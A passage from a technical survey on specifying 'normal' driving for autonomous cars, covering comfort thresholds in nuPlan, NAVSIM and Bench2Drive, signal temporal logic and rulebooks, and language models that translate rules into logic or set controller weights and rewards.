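| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
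| Jerk along the road | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

The original proposal, *NuPlan* (2021), listed "vehicle oscillation" as a measure of comfort, but the later list has no such measure. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) states that a single value outside its limit reduces the comfort score to zero.

NAVSIM uses the same limits. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) explains that the limits derive from human driving, but not how far each one lies from typical driving. The nuPlan (2023) documentation describes a dataset of more than 1,300 hours from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, human drivers passed the comfort check 99.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult scenes, the quantity closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit, for human drivers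 and for two planners. The limits therefore seem to mark what human drivers almost never exceed, a much looser standard than normal driving.

By the sine formula, these limits are loose for slow oscillation. At one cycle every four seconds, a car could swing almost 2 m to each side, well into the next lane, before reaching the lateral acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s². The car that wove 0.6 m to each side stays below a third of the limits on both lateral acceleration and total jerk. At 1 Hz, however, the jerk limit would allow swings of only about 3 cm to each side, before any smoothing.

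NAVSIM's version of the check is even weaker. Zhu and colleagues point out that its motion model always outputs a lateral acceleration of zero, so no car can fail that limit. Cars failed the comfort check as a whole in 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. In one scene, a visibly oscillating plan passed and scored higher overall than the human driver, 0.979 against 0.878.

This is partly because NAVSIM scores the car's motion after a simulated controller has followed the plan, and the controller smooths out some of the wobble. To measure the plan itself, Zhu and colleagues add up how much the change in heading varies from one half-second step to the next. The total is zero on a straight line or a steady bend, so they can calculate it without a reference line. When they smoothed one planner's routes, this total fell by 70 to 74%, while the average overall score changed by less than 0.01. The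 car's motion matters more than the plan for a passenger's comfort, but a planner that depends on its controller to remove oscillation may drive differently with another controller.

The limits can also fail when they are moved to another system. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark that borrowed nuPlan's limits. nuPlan records ten readings a second, smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds. Bench2Drive records twenty readings a second, but its code was written for ten, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also smoothed over only 0.35 seconds and compared yaw rates in degrees with limits in radians. The last mistake made the yaw rate limit about 57 times stricter, so a car at 36 km/h would fail in any bend with a radius below about 600 m.

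As a result, the check failed almost every moving car. Across eight driving models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. Correcting the program reduced this only to 0.66, because a stationary car still meets every limit. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored each stretch of road instead of each second, the correlation fell to 0.06. A limit on crossings per minute also favours cars that stand still, and counting crossings per kilometre would avoid this.

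Limits based on ordinary driving can also penalise a car for responding correctly to an emergency. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves comfort out of its main comparisons on Bench2Drive partly for this reason, since many of the scenarios require hard braking or a sharp swerve. A criterion for "drive normally" needs an exception for such emergencies.

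Separate limits for each driving style would match the instruction more closely. Rothenhäusler et al. use one set of limits on acceleration and jerk for a "normal" driver and another for an "aggressive" one, and show a third for public transport. The sets are nested, so driving that meets a stricter set also meets the looser ones.

A tight limit on lateral acceleration, meant to make the ride smoother, can increase lateral deviation if it is built into the controller. One of the cars that Gopiao tested could not exceed 3.5 m/s² and turned wide whenever a bend required more. The tests included a turn with a radius of 7.6 m at 4.4 m/s², which means a speed of about 21 km/h. At that speed, a car limited to 3.5 m/s² needs a radius of at least 9.6 m, so it will leave its reference line unless it slows down.

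### From a one-tenth-scale track to a road

The model car's limit of 0.3 m isn't suitable for a road, either as it is or scaled up. In the crash log, the distances to the two walls add up to about 3.1 m, so a car in the middle of that track has roughly 1.5 m on each side. A full-size car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on each side. A swing of 0.3 m uses a fifth of the room on the track but more than a third of the room in the lane.

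Multiplying the limit by ten gives 3 m, which would put a full-size car in the next lane. Lateral speed needs a different factor, because if lengths grow tenfold and accelerations stay the same, speeds grow by the square root of ten. The 0.5 m/s threshold then becomes about 1.6 m/s. If it stayed at 0.5 m/s, ordinary lane changes would count as high lateral speed, since a car that changes lanes in five seconds averages 0.7 m/s sideways.

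The model car's default limit on lateral acceleration is 10 m/s², about twice nuPlan's and nearly three times the most that Gopiao's more cautious car could reach. That may suit a small racing car with nobody inside, but on a road it would allow cornering that few passengers could tolerate.

An engineer would do better to record attentive drivers on the shopping street and calculate their average offset, the size and number of their swings, and their lateral acceleration and jerk. She could then set each limit just outside the drivers' usual range and check the car using the same sampling rate and smoothing.

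## Joining the limits into one rule over time

A speed range, a limit on sideways swings and a minimum distance from the wall don't yet make a rule. Someone still has to decide whether the car must keep to each limit at every instant, on average or most of the time, and which limit gives way when two conflict. The table applies the range of 40 to 50 km/h to four imagined one-minute drives along the shopping street:

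| Drive | Average (km/h) | At every instant | On average | 90% of the time | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h, but 38 for three seconds behind a turning van | 44.7 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Accepts |
| 30 km/h for half the minute, 60 for the other half | 45 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Objects |
| 46 km/h, then 15 seconds at a red light | 34.5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Accepts |
| 46 km/h, with a five-second burst at 70 | 48 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Objects |

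None of the three versions matches the passenger's judgment on all four drives. The upper and lower limits need different treatment, because even a short burst at 70 km/h is a fault, while a few seconds below 40 usually isn't.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas compare a single reading with a threshold, such as v ≥ 40. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) sets out the operators that combine these comparisons and extend them over an interval. The interval is measured from the moment the program evaluates the formula, so [0, 5] means the next five seconds.

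The logic also has a score called robustness, which is positive if the drive meets the formula and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score is the margin by which the drive meets or breaks the formula. For the formula v ≥ 40, the score is v − 40.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| always[a, b] P | P holds at every reading in the interval | The lowest score of P in the interval |
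| eventually[a, b] P | P holds at one reading or more | The highest score of P in the interval |
| P until[a, b] Q | Q holds at some reading in the interval, and P holds up to then | The best result over the possible moments for Q, taking the lower of Q's score then and P's lowest score up to then |
| P and Q | Both hold | The lower score |
| P or Q | At least one holds | The higher score |
| not P | P doesn't hold | The score of P with its sign reversed |

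Suppose four speed readings are 42, 45, 38 and 44 km/h. Their margins above 40 are 2, 5, −2 and 4. "Always v ≥ 40" has a robustness of −2, so the car broke the rule by 2 km/h at its worst moment. "Eventually v ≥ 40" has a robustness of 5.

### "Drive normally" as one formula

The thresholds in Baumann and colleagues' hints for the model car combine into a single formula. Here w is the distance to the nearer wall in metres, and |d| is the lateral deviation without its sign:

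always[0, 2] (v ≥ 5 and v ≤ 7 and |d| ≤ 0.3 and w ≥ 0.4)

These are the margins for the printed example of abnormal driving:

| Condition | Worst reading | Margin | Margin divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at least 5 m/s | 0.9 m/s | −4.1 m/s | −0.82 |
| Speed at most 7 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 5.9 m/s | 0.84 |
| Lateral deviation at most 0.3 m | 0.65 m | −0.35 m | −1.17 |
| Distance to wall at least 0.4 m | 0.1 m | −0.3 m | −0.75 |

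The robustness of the whole formula is the lowest of the four margins, which here is −4.1, for speed. Which margin is lowest depends on the units, because the formula compares metres per second with metres. If the program recorded distances in centimetres, the lowest margin would be −35, for lateral deviation. The choice of units doesn't affect whether the car passes, but it does affect which fault looks worst and how bad the drive looks overall. That matters if a controller uses the score to decide what to correct.

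Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units and makes lateral deviation the worst of the three failures. But distance can't fall below zero, so a car touching the wall scores only −1 on distance, and a swing of 0.65 m counts as worse than hitting the wall. It would be better to divide each margin by an amount that passengers find about equally bad, perhaps 1 m/s of speed, 0.2 m of deviation and 0.1 m of clearance. The three failures would then score −4.1, −1.75 and −3. Choosing those amounts also takes judgement, but an engineer can ask passengers about them.

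A limit on |d| still can't tell drive 6 (the cyclist) from drive 10 (the 0.6 m weave), but a formula that looks for swings to both sides can:

always not (eventually[0, 4] d > 0.3 and eventually[0, 4] d < −0.3)

The car must never go more than 0.3 m to the left of its line and more than 0.3 m to the right within the same four seconds. If drive 10 took four seconds for a full weave, it exceeded the limit by 0.3 m on each side, so its robustness is −0.3. Drive 6 went well past 0.3 m on one side but never crossed to the other, so its robustness is 0.3. As with counting crossings, the program should first subtract the car's average offset from d.

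### Grace periods and exceptions

To allow brief dips below 40 km/h, an engineer can require the car to recover within five seconds:

always (if v < 40, then eventually[0, 5] v ≥ 40)

The drive that slowed behind the turning van passes, but so does a car that otherwise stays at 35 km/h and touches 40 for an instant every five seconds. Replacing the last part with "eventually[0, 5] always[0, 10] v ≥ 40" prevents this, because the car then has to stay at or above 40 for ten seconds after it recovers. The program also needs a rule for the end of the recording, where fewer than ten seconds may remain.

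A grace period is easy to describe badly in words. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small language models on translation into logic, quotes a benchmark requirement, "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers couldn't work out its meaning even with the official formula, and none of their systems reproduced that formula.

The basic operators cannot directly express "90% of the time" or "on average". An engineer can first calculate a running average or percentage, then treat it as another signal with its own threshold.

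An engineer writes exceptions as conditions. Under "Always (if no pedestrian is within 30 m, then v ≥ 40)", a car can slow for children without breaking the rule, much as with the slow-driving checker. Each exception adds another threshold, and the engineer has to think of it in advance. A condition such as "the light is red" is also only true or false, with no margin to measure, so she has to assign it an arbitrary large score, positive when true and negative when false.

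### Deciding which rule gives way

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy handle conflicts between rules by ranking them instead of listing exceptions. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

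Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to cases where a car has to break a rule. If any speeding scores 1 and none scores 0, a car that has exceeded the limit for a second can't improve its score by slowing down. They suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the greatest excess. By the second measure, five seconds at 70 km/h in a 50 zone scores 100, and five seconds at 52 scores 10. Robustness doesn't account for duration, so a car that reaches 70 for an instant gets the same score as one that does 70 for the whole trip.

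Rules can come from customers' expectations as well as traffic law, according to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), so a rulebook can include a passenger's idea of normal driving. Two rules can also have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other. Censi and colleagues leave some rules unranked to give developers freedom over details that don't matter.

The cyclist is a case where the ranking does matter. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide comes up behind a cyclist in a 3.5 m lane with a dashed line on its far side. The cyclist's outer elbow is 0.8 m from the kerb, and the clearance rule requires 1.5 m. The car has four options:

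| Option | Needless waiting (s) | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the lane line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass inside the lane, 0.9 m from the cyclist | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cross the line and pass at 1.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cross the line and pass at 2.0 m | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

Needless waiting means time spent behind the cyclist while the oncoming lane is free. If avoiding it ranks highest, followed by clearance and then lane keeping, the best option is to cross the line by 0.6 m. If clearance and lane keeping swap places, the best option is to pass the cyclist closely while staying in the lane. Censi and colleagues get the same reversal in a similar example with an obstacle in the road.

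The definition of waiting matters as much as the ranking. If a van is coming the other way, both options that cross the line lead to a collision, which a still higher rule forbids. Waiting is then not needless, so the car can stay behind the cyclist without breaking any rule. If all waiting broke the rule, the car would squeeze past at 0.9 m rather than wait. Moving the waiting rule to the bottom of the list wouldn't help, because the car would then stay behind every cyclist while the lane was too narrow.

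The answer changes again if the line is solid. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines. One forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. On such a road, lane keeping and clearance both have to rank above avoiding a wait, so the car stays behind.

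With a strict order, a large breach of a lower-priority rule never outweighs a small breach of a higher-priority one. In a weighted cost function, avoiding a long enough delay can justify passing a cyclist too closely. The strict order seems safer for cyclists, but the exact point at which a score rises above zero then matters a great deal.

### Testing for overlap between sets of actions

An engineer can map a phrase to a set of acceptable actions, rather than to one formula, and check whether the car's action is in that set. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) uses this method to test whether driving models act in line with the reasoning they write out beforehand.

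They use three classes of action: accelerate, maintain and decelerate. At 5 m/s or more, "maintain speed" maps to maintain or accelerate. Below 5 m/s it maps only to accelerate, because a slow car that plans to "maintain speed" is usually still building up to its cruising speed. "Follow at a safe distance" counts as maintaining speed if the time to collision with the vehicle ahead is above two seconds, and otherwise as slowing down.

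The car's action can also belong to two classes. Above 1 m/s, a commanded change of more than 10% counts only as accelerating or decelerating, while a smaller change also counts as maintaining. The car passes if the two sets share at least one class:

| Current speed (m/s) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Car's action | "Maintain speed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 7.5 | Maintain or decelerate | Maintain or accelerate | Pass |
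| 8.0 | 7.0 | Decelerate | Maintain or accelerate | Fail |
| 3.0 | 3.1 | Maintain or accelerate | Accelerate | Pass |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | Maintain or decelerate | Accelerate | Fail |

This avoids forcing a single meaning on a phrase that people would also find unclear. But because the test checks one command at a time, it can miss a gradual change. A car at 8 m/s could receive five commands in a row to slow by 9% of its current speed, and each would count as maintaining speed. After carrying out all five, the car would be travelling at just below 5 m/s.

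Overlap can also make a model look better than it is. Between 2 and 4 m/s, the model Alpamayo R1 essentially held its speed in all 1,357 cases where its reasoning called for acceleration and all 1,060 where it called for slowing. Nguyen and colleagues found that it passed only when a tiny change in speed happened to be in the right direction. Another model, ORION, matched its reasoning much more often. But when the researchers shuffled the words of reasoning that had made ORION brake, it still braked, so a match between words and driving doesn't show that the words caused the driving.

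Nguyen and colleagues average the results by distance rather than time. At ten readings a second, a ten-second stop at a red light produces 100 readings, while two seconds of cruising produces 20. They therefore calculate the share of passes within each metre of road and then average over the metres, so the stop counts as one metre. Averaging speed the same way would keep the drive that stopped at a red light from failing an average speed criterion.

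### Translating words into logic

Few passengers could write these formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, translated traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which also attaches time intervals to its operators. Their prompt contains two rules with worked translations, and they intend a person to check the output. A later review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), reports that the method was 72.91% accurate with GPT-4.

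Even one of the worked translations in the prompt seems to be wrong. The rule is that a driver should signal for t seconds before overtaking. The formula requires only that the signal was on at some moment in the last t seconds, so a single flash would satisfy it.

Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their 20 rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model got 12 right when given worked examples and the rules in ordinary language, and 11 when the rules were rewritten in a more regular form of English. It got 15 when given no examples but told to identify who does what and describe the scene before writing code. A difference of three rules out of 20 is weak evidence that the last method is better. All three methods failed on the rule about narrow lanes, because none captured that the narrowness is the reason for the ban.

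Another translation error turned "straight ahead or left" into "straight ahead and left". Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. The model also often translated phrases such as "safe distance" into a label with no number, which can leave a program unable to check a recording against the rule even if the translation preserves its meaning.

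Newer models do better on instructions for robots. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested translation into linear temporal logic, which works with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in street 5". They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. These are the percentages correct:

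| Translator | Robot errands | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' own | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

Their own translator is small enough to run on a robot. It picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, so its formulas are always well formed but can still have the wrong meaning.

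All the translators did worst on nested formulas, in which one condition over time contains another. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) also found that success fell as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. Grace periods may therefore be hard to translate, since "recover within five seconds and stay there for ten" already has three levels.

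Schön and colleagues gave every translator a list of the statements it could use. Without such a list, matching words to the right signals can be the hardest part. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time on three sets of tasks, but its accuracy fell to between 38.8% and 73.6% when the terms also had to match the system's own signals. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o scored only 14.7% on requirements that depended on context, mostly because it used the wrong names or invented new ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same mistake is easy to make in a car, where "stay in the middle" could mean the lane or the racing line.

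Some wrong formulas look right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes one that resembled a standard "if this happens, then respond" pattern but was true in the wrong circumstances. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, gives the example of a model that treated "unless" as "not", when the word meant that a duty lasts until something happens.

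Sometimes an instruction has two meanings. If a passenger says "keep above 40 and stay in the middle of the lane unless there's a cyclist", the exception might apply only to the lane position, or to the speed as well. A car that slows to 30 km/h behind a cyclist breaks the rule under the first reading but not the second. Fushimi and colleagues' system outputs a formula for each plausible reading, with a score for how well the grammar supports it. They suggest showing the user the path each formula would produce, so that she can choose between them before the vehicle moves.

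## Letting a language model choose the numbers

Even a correct translation into logic can leave the thresholds open. Several recent systems leave the choice of numbers to a language model, in four main ways:

| Method | What the language model outputs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared styles | The name of a style | At each request |
| Direct weights | Weights for the controller's cost function and a target speed | At each request |
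| Reward settings | Weights, limits and a preferred speed for a reward function | Before training |
| Model as judge | A score for each action the car takes | During training |

The ETH model car used a version of direct weights.

### Picking from prepared styles

*A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to three answers: aggressive, normal or conservative. A program then loads a matching set of twelve settings into Apollo, an open-source automated driving system. The settings include weights on speed error and jerk, and limits on acceleration and on how sharply the car may cut across the lane.

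The researchers built the sets as follows:

1. They simulated a lane change with many combinations of settings. The car started at 126 km/h, with the surrounding traffic at 80 km/h.
2. They discarded failed runs, which left 425 of 465.
3. A clustering program sorted the remaining runs into three groups with similar behaviour. Lane-change time made up about 25% of the comparison and lateral acceleration about 32%.
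4. They named the groups aggressive (97 runs), normal (175) and conservative (153).
5. Within each group, they ranked the runs by their distance from the average of all the runs, and chose three sets of settings as low, medium and high intensity.

"Normal" therefore means the middle group of the runs the researchers simulated. If they had added a few hundred very gentle runs, that group would probably have become gentler too, even though passengers' idea of normal driving had not changed. The researchers also used earlier studies to set the acceleration limits for each style in advance: 2.5 m/s² for conservative, 2.75 m/s² for normal and 3 m/s² for aggressive.

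The ranking by intensity doesn't suit the word "normal", because a high score means that a run is unusual. It also went wrong for the aggressive style. These are the average lane-change times on a simulated Austrian motorway:

| Style | Low intensity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.5 s | 3.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Normal | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 4.4 s |
| Conservative | 5.2 s | 5.5 s | 6.2 s |

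The three styles are in the right order, but the "most aggressive" setting is the gentlest aggressive setting and almost the same as the quickest normal one. Each figure comes from a single drive along the route, so small differences may be due to chance.

An engineer can inspect and test all nine sets before anyone rides in the car. The language model can pick the wrong style, but it can't produce a combination that nobody has tried. A passenger would struggle to correct the numbers, though. For example, one setting for normal driving is a weight of 12,000 on a measure of sideways smoothness. Bi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people recognise the styles, and list this as future work.

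### Setting the weights directly

In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, the source of the passenger who was "feeling better now", the language model has more freedom. GPT-4o-mini rates six terms of the cost function on a scale of 1 to 10 and chooses a target speed. A program converts each rating into a weight:

weight = starting weight × rating / average of the six ratings

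The researchers tuned the starting weights by hand for smooth and safe driving. Six equal ratings would reproduce these weights, so they are in effect the system's built-in version of normal driving. The table compares the starting weights with the results of two requests, "I'm feeling dizzy" and "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally". The passenger made the second request either after riding with the dizzy settings or as a correction before those settings took effect. Each rating is followed by the weight it produces.

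| Cost term | Starting weight | "Dizzy" | "Normally", afterwards | "Normally", as a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 2.2 | 5 → 1.89 | 7 → 2.89 | 6 → 2.64 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 → 0.60 | 5 → 0.47 | 4 → 0.40 |
| Fast steering | 0.1 | 7 → 0.12 | 5 → 0.09 | 5 → 0.10 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 → 2.06 | 5 → 1.88 | 5 → 2.00 |
| Lateral deviation | 300 | 5 → 257 | 5 → 281 | 5 → 300 |
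| Collision risk | 100 | 5 → 86 | 5 → 94 | 5 → 100 |

The target speed was 10 m/s in all three cases. "Drive normally" left the weight on speed error above its starting value both times, by 31% in one case and 20% in the other.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because each weight depends on the other ratings. Collision risk keeps a rating of 5 for the dizzy passenger, but its weight falls to 86 because some of the other ratings are higher. When a passenger says "We are very late, please be quick", the same rating of 5 becomes a weight of 115. The controller responds mainly to the ratios between weights, so this higher weight doesn't make the car more cautious. Collision risk outweighs speed error by 45 to 1 for the dizzy passenger and by only 25 to 1 for the late one. The language model can't change a separate, very large penalty that applies when the estimated chance of a collision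 is too high.

In a simulated merge into traffic, the changes had little effect. The car averaged 3.33 m/s with the dizzy settings and 3.50 m/s after "drive normally". Even a target of 20 m/s produced only 3.52 m/s, because the surrounding traffic held the car back. Acceleration and fast steering were slightly higher for the dizzy passenger than for the one who had recovered, although the paper describes comfort requests as reducing both. "Be conservative" tied for the highest average acceleration. The differences are small and the paper gives one figure per request, so they could be noise. The model moved the weights in a sensible direction, but this did not clearly make the ride smoother.

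In another test, the researchers told the language model that the car had safely joined its lane and faced no immediate collision risk. The model lowered the rating for acceleration to 3, raised speed error to 7 and left the rest at 5. When the researchers applied these weights from the start of a ramp merge, before the description was true, the car hit another vehicle. The ratings for "drive normally" after the dizzy ride were the same except that acceleration was 5. That similarity is worrying, but nobody tried the "drive normally" ratings on that ramp, so they might have been safe.

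An engineer can read and change every weight, but the passenger can only respond to a description in ordinary words.

### Choosing the reward before training

The language model can also do its work long before anyone gets into the car. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, use one to set the reward function that trains a vision-language-action model:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

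Safety scores 1 if the time to collision is above a limit, and otherwise 0. Comfort scores 1 if steering and acceleration both stay within their limits. Efficiency is e^(−α|v − p|), where v is the car's speed, p is the preferred speed and α controls how quickly the score falls. With α at 0.5, a car 2 m/s above or below the preferred speed scores 0.37.

GPT-5 receives a description of the traffic situation and an instruction in one of three styles: conservative, neutral or aggressive. It proposes the weights, limits and preferred speed, within upper bounds the researchers set for each style. Experts then review the proposal, so they have the final say on what "neutral" means and can correct a bad number before it affects any driving. But the paper doesn't list the values for each style, and changing one later means retraining the model.

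The researchers compared these rewards with a version that used the same three weights (0.35, 0.35 and 0.30) for every style. Both versions drove in Bench2Drive, the simulated benchmark, where a higher driving score is better:

| Instruction | Speed, same weights (m/s) | Speed, weights by style (m/s) | Driving score, same weights | Driving score, weights by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7.86 | 7.72 | 82.19 | 79.50 |
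| Neutral | 7.66 | 6.34 | 81.96 | 82.03 |
| Conservative | 7.75 | 6.18 | 81.48 | 82.72 |

With the same weights for every style, the conservative car was slightly faster than the neutral one. Separate weights put the styles in the right order, mainly by slowing down the neutral and conservative cars. The neutral car was then only 0.16 m/s faster than the conservative one but 1.38 m/s slower than the aggressive one. A passenger who thinks of normal as halfway between conservative and aggressive would probably find the neutral car too cautious.

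Five people also watched short clips and rated from 0 to 10 how well the driving matched the instruction. The neutral clips averaged about 8.5, compared with 7.1 for SimLingo, the model the researchers started from. However, two evaluators rated the conservative clips above the aggressive ones in every situation and for every system, while the other three did the reverse. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect personal taste, particularly as the evaluators also had to consider comfort and safety.

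### Letting the model judge the driving

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, let a language model score the driving directly. A car on a simulated motorway learns to choose between five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. After each action in training, the language model receives the action, along with the car's speed and the time to collision in its lane before and after it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt lists three priorities: avoiding collisions, staying near 30 m/s if that is safe, and "smooth, human-like driving".

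This system has no definition of "human-like", its closest term to "normal". The meaning depends on how the language model scores thousands of separate actions, and no one can look it up as a number. An engineer can edit the prompt but must retrain the car to see the effect.

The researchers combined the scores with the simulator's own reward, which rises with speed and drops after a collision. The table gives results on the main motorway, with 100 test drives for each version. Success means finishing without a collision.

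| How the language model took part | Success, Qwen3-14B | Speed (m/s) | Success, Gemma3-12B | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose every action itself | 87% | 22.3 | 91% | 20.7 |
| Scores added to the reward | 91% | 23.2 | 95% | 22.3 |
| Scores averaged with the reward | 57% | 27.8 | 99% | 22.6 |
| Scores centred on zero, then added | 80% | 27.0 | 97% | 22.2 |

A car trained without any language model succeeded 89% of the time and averaged 26.8 m/s. The three versions that learned from scores had the same amount of training. With Gemma3-12B as the driver, the car stayed near the simulator's minimum of 20 m/s, although the prompt specified about 30 m/s. In one example, the car was traveling at 25 m/s and was six seconds from a possible collision ahead. The researchers thought a person would speed up, but both models kept the same speed.

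The high success rates also make slow driving look better than it is. Faster traffic in this simulator pulls away from a slow car, so the car soon has few vehicles nearby to hit. A passenger who asked for normal driving would probably not count 20.7 m/s (75 km/h) on an open motorway as a success.

The comparison between the last two rows of the table is hard to trust because the two methods may compute the same reward. If R is the simulator's reward and s is the language model's score from 0 to 1, the averaged reward is (R + s)/2. The centred version subtracts 0.5 from s, adds R and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. If that rescaling covers the full possible range, the result is also (R + s)/2. Yet with Qwen3-14B, averaging had a success rate 20 to 27 percentage points lower than centring in all six tests. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, so the code may differ from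 the printed formulas.

### How explicit should the reward be?

A reward can target one behaviour, such as low speed, or combine it with broader goals. *Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reward on a planner with four prepared strategies: base, aggressive, conservative and comfortable. The base strategy learned by imitating recorded drives, so its standard of ordinary driving comes from how the people in those recordings drove. Training with rewards then produced the other three.

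For the conservative strategy, the explicit reward favoured low speed and gentle acceleration. The implicit reward combined these with safety, smoothness and efficiency. The researchers measured average speed on 500 recorded scenarios. They measured overall planning quality on 100 simulated scenarios, using nuPlan's score out of 100.

| Epochs | Speed, explicit (m/s) | nuPlan score, explicit | Speed, implicit (m/s) | nuPlan score, implicit |
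|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.02 | 93.31 | 5.02 | 93.31 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 91.37 | 4.96 | 92.67 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 86.21 | 4.96 | 88.21 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 78.11 | 4.95 | 83.91 |
| 15 | 4.10 | 72.21 | 4.94 | 80.21 |
| 20 | 4.06 | 62.13 | 4.94 | 78.61 |

After 20 epochs, the explicit reward had cut the average speed by 19% and the planning score by a third. The implicit reward lowered the score by less than half as many points but barely changed the speed. Fan and colleagues conclude that a reward should balance the two approaches.

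The table also supports stopping training early, which is a simpler remedy. The first three epochs with the explicit reward produced about a third of the slowdown and lowered the planning score by under two points, while the last ten produced only a sixth of the slowdown and lowered the score by 16 points. After three epochs, the explicit version was slower and better at planning than the implicit version was from the fifth epoch onwards. An engineer who watched only the average speed would have missed the decline in planning, because the speed kept falling throughout, as requested.

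### Requests that don't mention driving

Passengers often describe their situation without saying how they want the car to drive. Given "I'm going to be late soon", Fan and colleagues' language model chooses the aggressive strategy. That is a reasonable guess, but the passenger might only have wanted a quicker route or been thinking aloud.

The choice may also raise the risk of a collision, which the passenger didn't mention. Across 2,000 recorded scenarios, the average planned speed was 12.5 m/s with the aggressive strategy and 10.6 m/s with the base strategy. At those speeds, a 10 km trip would be about two and a half minutes shorter with the aggressive strategy. Its planned paths led to a collision in 24 scenarios (1.20%), compared with 17 (0.85%) for the base strategy. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a passenger might reasonably want to hear about it first.

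*Language-Driven Cost Optimization* asks for confirmation. "I am running late" sets a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the follow-up "We are very late, please be quick" raises it to 20 m/s (72 km/h). The prompt has an entry for the car's top speed but none for the legal limit, so the language model would have the limit only if someone included it in the description of the scene.

Indirect requests are harder to classify. Bi and colleagues gave seven models 80 explicit commands and 80 implicit ones. The models averaged 93.6% on the explicit commands and 71.8% on the implicit ones. Adding the three most similar labelled examples to the prompt raised these averages to 97.0% and 82.0%. Language models wrote and labelled the examples, and people reviewed only the disputed cases. If the test commands came from the same process, the scores measure agreement with other language models more than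 with passengers.

Fan and colleagues report accuracies of 96.9% to 97.6% for three models that assigned one of four strategies to each of 1,000 requests. Their requests may have been easier. Even a correct label specifies only the driving style, and they acknowledge that a single label oversimplifies style, which depends on context.

The idea goes back to field tests by the LLM4AD project, where a system called Talk2Drive used GPT-4 to turn passengers' commands into high-level driving decisions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that it reduced how often people had to take over, but only at simplified intersections and in parking, with little other traffic. They borrowed its levels of directness for their own instructions, which range from explicit commands to hints. The newer systems described here have so far driven only in simulation.

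### A rule for "seems" and "maybe"

Some passengers are vague about the road as well as the driving. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, include a rule for this in their prompt. Their controller keeps a car in its lane on a road of unknown slipperiness, by restricting any action that would make the estimated chance of staying safe too low. The language model supplies four starting values:

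- how far the car may stray from its line: 3, 5 or 10
- the road's friction: 0.3 for icy, 0.5 for normal or 0.9 for dry
- the uncertainty about that friction: 0.05 or 0.3
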